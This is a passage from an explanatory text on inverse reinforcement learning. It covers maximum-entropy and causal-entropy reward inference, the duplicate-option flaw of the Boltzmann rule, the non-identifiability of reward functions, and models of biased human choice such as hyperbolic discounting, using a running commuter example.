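Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar exponential rule by a different argument. They started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching features, such as the commuter's averages of 0.2 slow trips and 0.8 tolls per morning. When a demonstrator errs, many mixtures of policies produce the same averages, and Abbeel and Ng had no way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues considered probability distributions over whole paths from start to finish. Among all those that match the observed averages, they chose the one with the highest *entropy*, $-\sum P \log P$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This distribution shows no preference between paths beyond what the averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

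$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}),$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ adds up the features met along it, and $\theta$ contains one weight per feature. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially likelier.

This derivation assumes nothing beyond the observed averages, and the reward is a by-product. A standard method of constrained optimisation attaches a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Gleave and Toyer show that these multipliers can be interpreted as the weights of a reward function. The argument justifies the formula as a cautious summary of the data but gives no independent reason to think that people make errors of this kind.

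Finding the weights means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the observed feature counts, the average log-likelihood is $\theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the feature counts that the model expects, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the expected feature counts. A feature's weight goes up if the person meets it more often than the model predicts, and down if less often, until the observed and expected counts match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local peaks below the highest one, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit.

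The commuter's two weights start at zero, so the model predicts an even split, with feature counts of (0.5, 0.5) for slow trips and tolls. Her actual counts are (0.2, 0.8), so the gradient is (−0.3, 0.3). Adding this gradient to the weights gives the toll road a lead of 0.6 and a predicted probability of 0.65. The gradient then shrinks to about (−0.15, 0.15). The weights eventually converge to (−0.69, 0.69), where the lead is $\ln 4$ and the predicted toll-road share is 0.8, matching her record.

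Unlike the weights from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, these weights have the same sign wherever the search starts, because weights that favoured the free road would predict mostly free-road trips. They still seem to imply that she enjoys paying tolls. With only two routes, every trip is either "toll paid" or "slow trip" and never both, so the record determines only the difference between the two weights.

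On a real road network, the difficult part is computing the expected feature counts. Twenty junctions in a row with two exits each already give about a million paths, far too many to list at every step of the search. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a procedure that works through the network twice:

1. In the backward pass, it starts from the possible end points and gives each a score of 1. Working back one step at a time, it scores each action by multiplying the exponential of the current state's reward by the score of the state that the action leads to. A state's score is the sum of its actions' scores.
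2. Dividing an action's score by its state's score gives the probability of taking that action.
3. In the forward pass, it starts from the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the person is to be in each state at each step.
4. Adding up those chances over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying the visits by the state's features gives the expected feature counts.

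The backward pass is itself a planning problem, and the algorithm has to solve it again each time the weights change. A lot of later work has tried to approximate this step. Gleave and Toyer describe versions of the algorithm that can learn rewards for simulated robots with continuous movements.

### Paths, actions and luck

Maximum entropy, which spreads probability over whole paths, gives different predictions from applying the Boltzmann rule at each fork. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 splits off at the start, while paths 1 and 2 divide later. Maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third. The action-level rule gives path 3 one half and the others one quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two equally good turns. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order and the action-level probabilities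 change. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, because they think paths with the same reward should be equally likely and the most rewarding policy should be the most probable.

Ziebart and colleagues' model can mispredict choices when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the commuter's two roads are equally good on average, but the free road has a level crossing that is equally likely to be open, which makes the trip better than average by 1, or closed, which makes it worse by 1. To handle random outcomes, the model uses an approximation that weights each action by the average of its exponentiated rewards. This is $(e^{1} + e^{-1})/2 = 1.54$ for the free road and 1 for the toll road. The model therefore predicts that she takes the free road 61 per cent of the time, as if she enjoyed the gamble. If she actually splits her trips evenly, the observer will wrongly infer that she dislikes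 the free road.

*Causal entropy*, which Ziebart introduced in later work, removes this bias. The entropy of a whole path includes randomness in the world as well as randomness in the person's choices, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in each choice, given what the person knows at the time:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

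The crossing then doesn't make the free road more appealing, and the model predicts an even split. The path version and the causal version make the same predictions when every action has a certain outcome.

As a model of a person, causal entropy amounts to assuming that she maximises expected reward plus a bonus, $\alpha$ times the entropy of each choice. Skalse and Abate give the resulting policy. It has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but it replaces $Q^*$ with a "soft" action value:

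$$Q^{S}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big).$$

The ordinary Boltzmann rule allows for errors in a person's current choice, but calculates the value of each action as if all her later choices will be optimal. The soft value allows for randomness in her later choices too, and is higher for situations that leave several good options open. In the three-path example with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, this adds $\ln 2$ to the value of the turning that leads to paths 1 and 2. The driver therefore takes that turning two thirds of the time, and each path again has a probability of one third.

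Skalse and Abate suggest that people might behave like this because they are cautious about their own mistakes. A traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows she sometimes misses trains may sensibly prefer the direct one. On this view, the entropy bonus is a rough stand-in for that caution.

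In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. Researchers still use both causal entropy and the 2008 path formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on the path formula, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies causal entropy to models of very large populations. Developers of language models also use the Boltzmann rule to learn from people's choices between two answers.

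### Identical options

The Boltzmann rule has a flaw that does not depend on what anyone wants. Let the toll road be better by 1 with $\beta = 1$, so that the commuter takes it with probability 0.73. Now a company opens a second toll road beside it, with the same toll, the same journey time and the same view. She has gained nothing, and her share of toll-road trips should stay where it was. The rule gives

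$$\frac{2e}{2e + 1} = 0.84.$$

Every further copy raises the share again, and with enough copies it approaches 1.

This happens because the derivation from random utility gives each option its own independent random term. Two identical toll roads should share one. If the commuter is in a hurry one morning, both roads become more attractive together, but the formula draws a separate term for each, so adding the second road raises the predicted chance that the commuter takes a toll road. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus paradox. Someone who is indifferent between a car and a bus should take each half the time, but if the bus company paints half its buses another colour and a modeller lists the colours separately, the car's predicted share drops to a third. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents a standard repair, which groups the buses together and gives the choice between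 colours its own scale parameter. The car's share moves back towards one half as the buses become more alike.

The same flaw distorts the goals an observer infers from behaviour. If the programmer lists two identical toll roads instead of one, and the commuter takes either of them on eight mornings out of ten, the best-fitting gap at $\beta = 1$ falls from 1.39 to 0.69. If the programmer lists eight toll lanes as separate actions, the gap falls to −0.69, and the observer concludes that she prefers the free road, even though her behaviour is the same in every case.

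Robots face an extreme form of this problem, because an arm can move from one point to another along infinitely many paths, most of them nearly the same as many others. Bobu and colleagues propose a replacement called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". In its simplest form, paths with identical features count as one option and share its probability. The two toll roads then split a single weight of $e$ between them, and their joint share stays at 0.73. The full version handles near-duplicates by dividing each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths surround it:

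$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}.$$

The similarity $s$ is greatest for paths with the same features and fades as their features move apart.

To compare LESS with the Boltzmann rule, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent chose the left. The other group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41 per cent chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule had predicted 23 per cent for the second group, and LESS had predicted 47.5 per cent.

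The observed choices differed from the Boltzmann prediction by a statistically significant margin, which is clear evidence against it. The support for LESS is weaker. Its prediction did not differ significantly from the choices, but with only 37 people in that condition, the test could easily have missed a moderate gap. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

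Better prediction should improve inference, and Bobu and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrations. Whichever rule had generated the demonstrations, LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the goal more accurately. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on whether people choose as it assumes. The simulations also showed that Boltzmann inference learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because their combined weight makes the demonstration look unlikely under any goal. It learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives.

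They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance while keeping it away from a laptop. The full set of possible paths was too large to compute, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues measured how much its conclusions changed from one sample to another. With single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave steadier conclusions than the Boltzmann rule for samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was steadier. They suggest this was because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its inference each time. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment could not show which method was more accurate.

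LESS also needs a list of features to decide which options are similar. In a further simulation, it still did better than the Boltzmann rule when the robot's list omitted features that affected which options the demonstrator saw as similar. Bobu and colleagues are cautious about this result because a missing feature could in principle make every option distinct to the person, and the Boltzmann rule might then work better. For example, an observer who records only time and cost would count the commuter's two toll roads as duplicates, but she may see them as different if one passes her daughter's school.

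## Why several goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly how the commuter turns her goals into choices, knows the odds of every outcome on every road, and can watch her for an unlimited number of mornings. The observer then knows her complete policy exactly, but still can't work out her reward function.

The simplest reason, noted by Ng and Russell, is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an indifferent person may therefore happen to behave exactly like someone with goals. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would then have to misread some people who do have goals.

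Modelling choices as noisy makes it possible to rule out indifference, though other ambiguities remain. A Boltzmann-rational person whose rewards are all zero chooses at random and takes each of two roads half the time, so someone who takes one road 80% of the time in the long run is not indifferent.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

So far, the reward has depended only on the state and the action. It can also depend on the state that follows, $s'$, which makes it $R(s,a,s')$. There are three standard ways to change such a reward function:

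- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible next states of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same.

Potential shaping works because the added terms cancel. Over a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, they sum to

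$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every path from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the comparison between any two paths stays the same.

For example, suppose the commuter can stop at a café on the way to work, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, and the café has a potential of 10 while every other state has a potential of zero. The reward for reaching the café rises by 9, and the reward for leaving it falls by 10. When she decides at home, the later loss is discounted to 9, so the two changes cancel. We therefore cannot tell from her record whether she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, or has no feelings about either.

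Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes leave the policy as it was under each of the three usual behavioural models:

| Change to the reward function | Optimal choice | Boltzmann-rational, known β | Maximum causal entropy, known α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | same behaviour | different | different |
| Potential shaping | same behaviour | same behaviour | same behaviour |
| Redistribution | same behaviour | same behaviour | same behaviour |
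| A bigger or smaller lead for the best action | same behaviour | different | different |

For the two noisy models, all the ambiguity comes from shaping and redistribution. Scaling changes behaviour in those columns only because the observer knows β or α. If the observer didn't know the parameter, a change in it could offset a change in the size of the rewards, and scaling would be ambiguous too.

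Many more goals fit the behaviour of someone who always chooses the best option. If the commuter always takes the toll road, it might be better for her than the free road by a cent or by a thousand dollars. If there is also a coast road that she never takes, her choices don't show whether she would prefer it to the free road.

This ambiguity need not cause harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that scaling, shaping and redistribution never change the ranking of policies in the environment where the behaviour was recorded. Under either noisy model, a navigation system that serves the same commuter on the same roads can use any reward function that fits and have zero regret. Under optimal choice, the system can still find the best policy if it is given every action that is optimal for her, but it may rank other policies wrongly.

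### Counting what is missing

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits a maximum-causal-entropy policy. Their rewards depend only on the state and action. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, as a guess at how good it is for the person to be there. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

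$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The policy determines the first term but not $v$. In a model with 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has 400 rewards to find. The policy has three free probabilities in each state, since the four must add up to one, so it supplies 300 numbers. The other 100 stay undetermined however long the observer watches. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the action value, which adds the immediate reward to the value of the future. The person's choices reveal differences between these sums, but not how much of each sum is immediate reward and how much is future value.

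*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential shaping, and gives no information about the reward in situations that the person never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the same finding partly to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar published it in 2002.

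### When the traffic changes

Suppose the toll road is jammed on half of all mornings, and the commuter has to choose her road before she knows about the traffic. The free road is worth −1 to her. Two accounts fit her behaviour equally well. If she hates jams and enjoys a clear run, a jammed trip on the toll road might be worth −2 and a clear one +2, which averages zero. If she doesn't care about jams, both kinds of trip might be worth zero. Either way, the toll road is worth 1 more on average than the free road, so at $\beta = 1$ she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings.

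These two reward functions differ by redistribution. Any given record is equally probable under both, so Bayes' rule never shifts the odds between them. If the observer initially thinks it twice as likely that she hates jams, the odds are still two to one after ten thousand mornings.

Now roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90 per cent. If she hates jams, the toll road is worth

$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 2 = -1.6,$$

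and the free road is better by 0.6. If she doesn't care, the toll road is still worth zero and is still better by 1. A system that wrongly assumes she doesn't care costs her 0.6 every morning, and one that wrongly assumes she hates jams costs her 1. An ambiguity that had no effect on any decision now determines which road the system recommends.

With rewards of ±2, the two accounts agree until jams affect 75 per cent of mornings. With more extreme rewards, a smaller change in the odds makes them disagree. Values of −100 and +100 also average zero at even odds, but if the chance of a jam rises to just 51 per cent, the toll road is worth −2 and the free road is better. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result: however slightly the transition probabilities change, any observed policy fits some pair of reward functions that disagree as much as possible in the new environment. They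 illustrate this with a grid whose floor is slippery, so that a step to the right may slide diagonally up or down. Two reward functions both favour moving right on that floor, but one of them favours moving left once the floor stops being slippery.

The same holds for discounting. A system that plans for the café with $\gamma = 0.8$ counts the reward for arriving as 9 but the penalty for leaving as 8. This makes the stop look better by 1, for a reason unrelated to the commuter, and increasing the potential can make the error arbitrarily large.

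These theorems describe the worst case, and nobody would seriously propose that a clear road is worth a hundred times the drawback of the free one. Skalse and Abate point out that the relevant ambiguity may be much smaller if the true reward function is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple ones. But an algorithm that prefers simplicity would assign zero to jammed and clear trips alike, and many drivers do mind traffic jams. The assumption used to choose between reward functions has to come from something other than her driving record.

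Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action, as Cao and colleagues do, doesn't help much either. This rules out redistribution alone, but Skalse and Abate note that redistribution combined with shaping is still possible. "Stuck in traffic" becomes a separate state, the −2 is assigned to the time she spends in it, with a small adjustment for discounting, and both accounts still fit.

This weakens one of the main arguments for inferring goals, that a goal should carry over to new conditions better than a habit does. The commuter's inferred goal carries over when the toll changes, because the model lists the toll separately and she has faced different tolls. It may fail when the traffic changes, because she has faced only one level of traffic.

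### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. An ambiguity is *representational* if no environment could resolve it. For example, someone whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves the same in every environment as someone whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their zero point and units. Amin and Singh also put the all-zero reward in this category, and do not require an algorithm to detect it. An ambiguity is *experimental* if it arises because the observer has watched the person in too few environments, as in the jam example.

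One illustration is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It could be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so. Moving the walls and watching the agent again can show which is true. In one new maze, the agent goes to $y$ when that takes 4 steps or fewer and $x$ would take 11 or more, which shows that $y$ is rewarding and gives a rough idea of how the two rewards compare.

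If an experimenter could design any environment at all, surprisingly few would be enough. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state, and proceed in two stages:

1. They pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which is better. Each round halves the number of candidates, so ten rounds find the best of 1,000 states, and a similar search finds the worst.
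2. For every other state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. They adjust the odds until the agent is about indifferent, halving the range of possible odds each time. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

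Nobody can rebuild a city to study one commuter, and Amin and Singh consider such power unrealistic. If the experimenter has a fixed set of environments, they propose choosing the one that would rule out the most remaining reward functions even if the agent gave the least helpful response. This needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. They tested the approach in simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze had at least one square whose estimated reward was off by more than 5.

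Cao and colleagues need far fewer environments, usually just two, because they assume a noisy person whose choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not only which is better. Their method applies the formula above to each environment and sets the two rewards equal. The reward cancels out, which leaves linear equations for the values of the states. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, because that false reward then fits both policies.

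Watching the commuter during the roadworks would help show whether she hates jams. At $\beta = 1$ she should take the toll road on 35 per cent of mornings if she hates them and 73 per cent if she doesn't. Four toll-road trips in ten mornings would favour the explanation that she hates jams by about ten to one. But her choices would not reveal her whole reward function. The free road is the same in both environments, so they still couldn't show whether she dislikes turning onto it or driving along it. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

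An observer can also separate immediate rewards from future ones by comparing people who discount the future differently. In the café example, one driver weights the pain of leaving by 0.9 and a more impatient driver weights it by 0.8. If both have the same reward function, the difference in how often they stop shows how bad leaving is. This works in theory but is hard to arrange, because people who share every goal and differ only in patience are rare, and the observer would have to know how patient each one is.

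Observing someone who faces a deadline may be more practical. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues about people whose task ends on a known date. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state matter, and each earlier step brings in more of the future. One person's changing behaviour can therefore replace observations from several environments, if her actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes and her reward function stays the same throughout. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if her reward function changes, the ambiguity can return at every time step. It narrows the possibilities by assuming that rewards change only a few times, or that they all draw on a small set of shared features.

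*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers settings where several agents respond to one another. Its aim is to find a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour, rather than to recover the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

### Choosing one reward by convention

When more environments aren't available, researchers often use a rule to choose one of the reward functions that fit. A common convention in econometrics sets the reward of one chosen action to a known value, such as zero, in every state. This supplies the one number per state that is missing by Cao and colleagues' count. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the calculation can be simple under a similar convention. A standard classifier estimates the policy, and a few regressions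 then recover the one reward function that satisfies the convention.

The answer is unique only because of the convention. If the programmer sets the reward for driving on to zero in every traffic state, the inferred reward will imply that the commuter doesn't care about jams, even if she does. Economists can defend such a choice when the action really is neutral, such as declining to buy anything.

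*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses different rules for learning from several imperfect demonstrators. It finds that constant rewards, which explain nothing, still satisfy its basic constraints. It gets rid of such empty explanations by penalising rewards that make untried actions look optimal and favouring those under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by a wide margin. This can't settle the question about the jams, though, because both accounts of the commuter give every policy the same score at the original level of traffic.

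### Asking the person

A navigation system could ask the commuter whether she minds traffic jams. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that works out which questions to ask. In the paper's example, someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

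Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter $\beta_i$, which measures how consistently the person attends to it, as well as a weight $\theta_i$, which measures how much she cares about it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects her demonstrations, so a low value of either looks the same. (This is partly an ambiguity about how she chooses, a wider problem that arises whenever the observer doesn't know the planner.)

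Their method starts from the idea that a feature someone is controlling should vary little between demonstrations:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies. It compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter.
2. It works out which set of features the person most probably neglected. A language model supplies a prior about which ones are likely to matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant details.
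3. It tells her, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.
4. It combines the old and new demonstrations, and gives each set more weight on the features she was attending to at the time.

In simulation, these targeted requests recovered the reward more accurately than random requests or additional demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when they were told what the robot was unsure about than when they received no guidance or watched the robot move.

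The improvement depends on the relevant feature being on the robot's list, since the robot can ask only about listed features. A system that records only time and cost could not ask about jams. The improvement also depends on the person attending to the laptop once the robot has mentioned it, and on her new demonstrations showing what she wanted all along. But a question can prompt someone to be careful about something she had never cared about, and her new demonstrations would look the same either way.

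## Systematic errors written into the model

The commuter from the earlier example values her time at 10 dollars an hour but wrongly believes that the toll road saves her 40 minutes instead of 20. The free road is better for her, but she thinks the time saved is worth 1.67 dollars more than the toll, so at $\beta = 1$ per dollar she takes the toll road on 84 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes that she knows the journey times and errs only at random will infer that she values her time at 20 dollars an hour, because that value predicts 84 per cent. Observing more mornings makes the estimate more precise, but it converges to twice the true value.

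Random errors partly cancel, but errors that always lean the same way accumulate as evidence for the wrong goal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose not smoking is better for her by 1, and she smokes for 30 days in a row. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the opposite hypothesis, that smoking is better by 1, by $e$ each day. After a month the odds against the truth are about ten trillion to one, yet the observer's model still predicts very well that she will smoke the next day. Assuming a lower $\beta$ weakens the conclusion but doesn't explain the behaviour, since even someone choosing by coin toss would smoke 30 days in a row only once in a billion months.

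In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans used an invented example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing earns a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. The first allowed only for random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it implied that finishing was almost certainly worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate of $R$ jumped back to roughly where it had started, because only very high noise could account for the whole sequence, so nine days of observation had revealed almost nothing about how much she cared. The second model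 also allowed for a bias towards immediate rewards, and it never gave a high probability to her not caring.

### How temptation reverses a preference

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, it multiplies a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+d)$. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between 100 dollars on one day and 110 dollars on the next. The table compares the discounted values of the two sums at different delays, with $\gamma = 0.95$ for the exponential case.

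| Days until the 100 dollars | 100 dollars, hyperbolic | 110 dollars, hyperbolic | 100 dollars, exponential | 110 dollars, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 104.5 |

An exponential discounter compares $100\gamma^d$ with $110\gamma^{d+1}$. Dividing both by $100\gamma^d$ shows that she prefers the larger sum if $1.1\gamma > 1$. This condition doesn't depend on the delay $d$, so she doesn't change her mind as the day approaches. A month ahead, the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the larger sum, but she prefers the smaller one once it is less than nine days away, although she has learned nothing new.

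Evans and colleagues model two kinds of people who have such reversals. A *naive* person expects her future self to rank the options as she ranks them today. A *sophisticated* person predicts her own reversals correctly. Both choose by the Boltzmann rule, using an expected value that depends on how far in the future an action lies:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}(a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',\,d+1}(a')\big].$$

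Here $d$ is the delay, $k$ is the strength of the discounting, and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take next. When she acts, $d$ is zero. The naive person predicts $a'$ as if the delay will still be $d+1$ when she makes that choice, while the sophisticated person correctly sets it to zero.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues test the idea on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If the two branches are the same to her, this is odd whatever she prefers. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that doughnut shop and eats at the café.

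In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be a pleasure first and a regret afterwards. Some invented numbers show how this produces both walks. Let the doughnut be worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and the café nothing on arrival and 14 a step later, with $k = 1$. At the start, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six:

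$$\text{doughnut: } \frac{10}{5} - \frac{6}{6} = 1, \qquad \text{café: } \frac{14}{8} = 1.75.$$

One step from the doughnut shop, the order has changed:

$$\text{doughnut: } \frac{10}{2} - \frac{6}{3} = 3, \qquad \text{café: } \frac{14}{5} = 2.8.$$

Alice is naive, so she heads for the café and gives in to a doughnut on the way. Beth has the same rewards but foresees that she would give in on the short route. From where she stands, the doughnut is worth 1, while reaching the café by a detour of two extra steps is worth $14/10 = 1.4$, so she takes the detour.

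An observer can run the calculation backwards to infer the café's later reward, $x$. Alice set out towards the café, so $x/8$ was more than 1, and she gave in at the doughnut shop, so $x/5$ was less than 3. If the observer knows the other numbers and ignores noise, $x$ must lie between 8 and 15. If someone who didn't discount at all walked straight to the café, the observer could infer only that $x$ is above 4.

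In practice the observer knows none of these numbers, so Evans and colleagues jointly infer the rewards, the person's beliefs about which restaurants are open, the strength of her discounting, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy she is. They give every value within a fixed range the same prior probability, then weigh each combination by how likely it makes the observed walk. They model the person as a short computer program, and use general-purpose software to work out which settings would have produced the behaviour. To add a new bias, they edit the program and don't need to derive a new inference method.

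The resulting conclusions depend on one another. Alice's walk implies either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, another explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles but did not know it was closed. The inferred appeal of noodles is high only in combination with her belief that the shop was open.

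A model that allows for temptation can infer that someone prefers the option she chose less often. In one test, the same person picks the doughnut shop twice and the café once, after a detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this rises if the prior gives less weight to high noise. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as a random error.

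Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check the model's inferences against, so they compared them with people's judgements. They showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Two other groups, of 31 and 40 people, saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest. On the three-trip puzzle, 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) thought that the person preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. The figures are close, but the split is too even to show which way people in general lean, and a share of people is not the same measure as a degree of belief.

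### Biases as changes to one equation

Temptation and false belief are two biases among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, organise others around the Bellman equation, the standard rule for working out how good a state is for someone who plans perfectly:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Each bias changes one part of it.

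| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks a worse action |
| The probabilities $P$ | Illusion of control | Treats outcomes as more certain than they are or, with the setting reversed, as nearly equally likely |
| The probabilities $P$ | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
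| The reward $R$ | Loss aversion | Gives losses a different weight from gains, and shrinks large amounts of either |
| The sum of present and future | Neglect of duration | Seeks the best single moment instead of the best total |
| The discounting | Short-sightedness, in three forms | Uses a lower $\gamma$, stops planning after a few steps, or discounts hyperbolically |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias at many strengths. They used 20 random decision problems of ten states and two actions, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave an observer up to 30 steps of behaviour. They first measured how much the observer could learn if it knew the person's bias exactly. Every bias except loss aversion made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, for at least one setting of its strength, and optimism helped most. The researchers had expected a perfectly rational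 person's rewards to be the easiest to infer.

A perfect planner often does the same thing for many different goals, so its goal can be hard to infer from its behaviour. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever its reward function, and the observer gave the true goal a typical probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if it cared a lot about speed, and the observer's typical probability for the true goal rose to about 50 per cent.

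Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference between what rational and noisy behaviour reveal about rewards can be as large as possible. In some problems with one state and two actions, rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions is the true one, while a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals it exactly. A noisy person errs less often when she has more to lose, so her error rate shows how much is at stake, which perfect choices would not show. The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy and her $\beta$.

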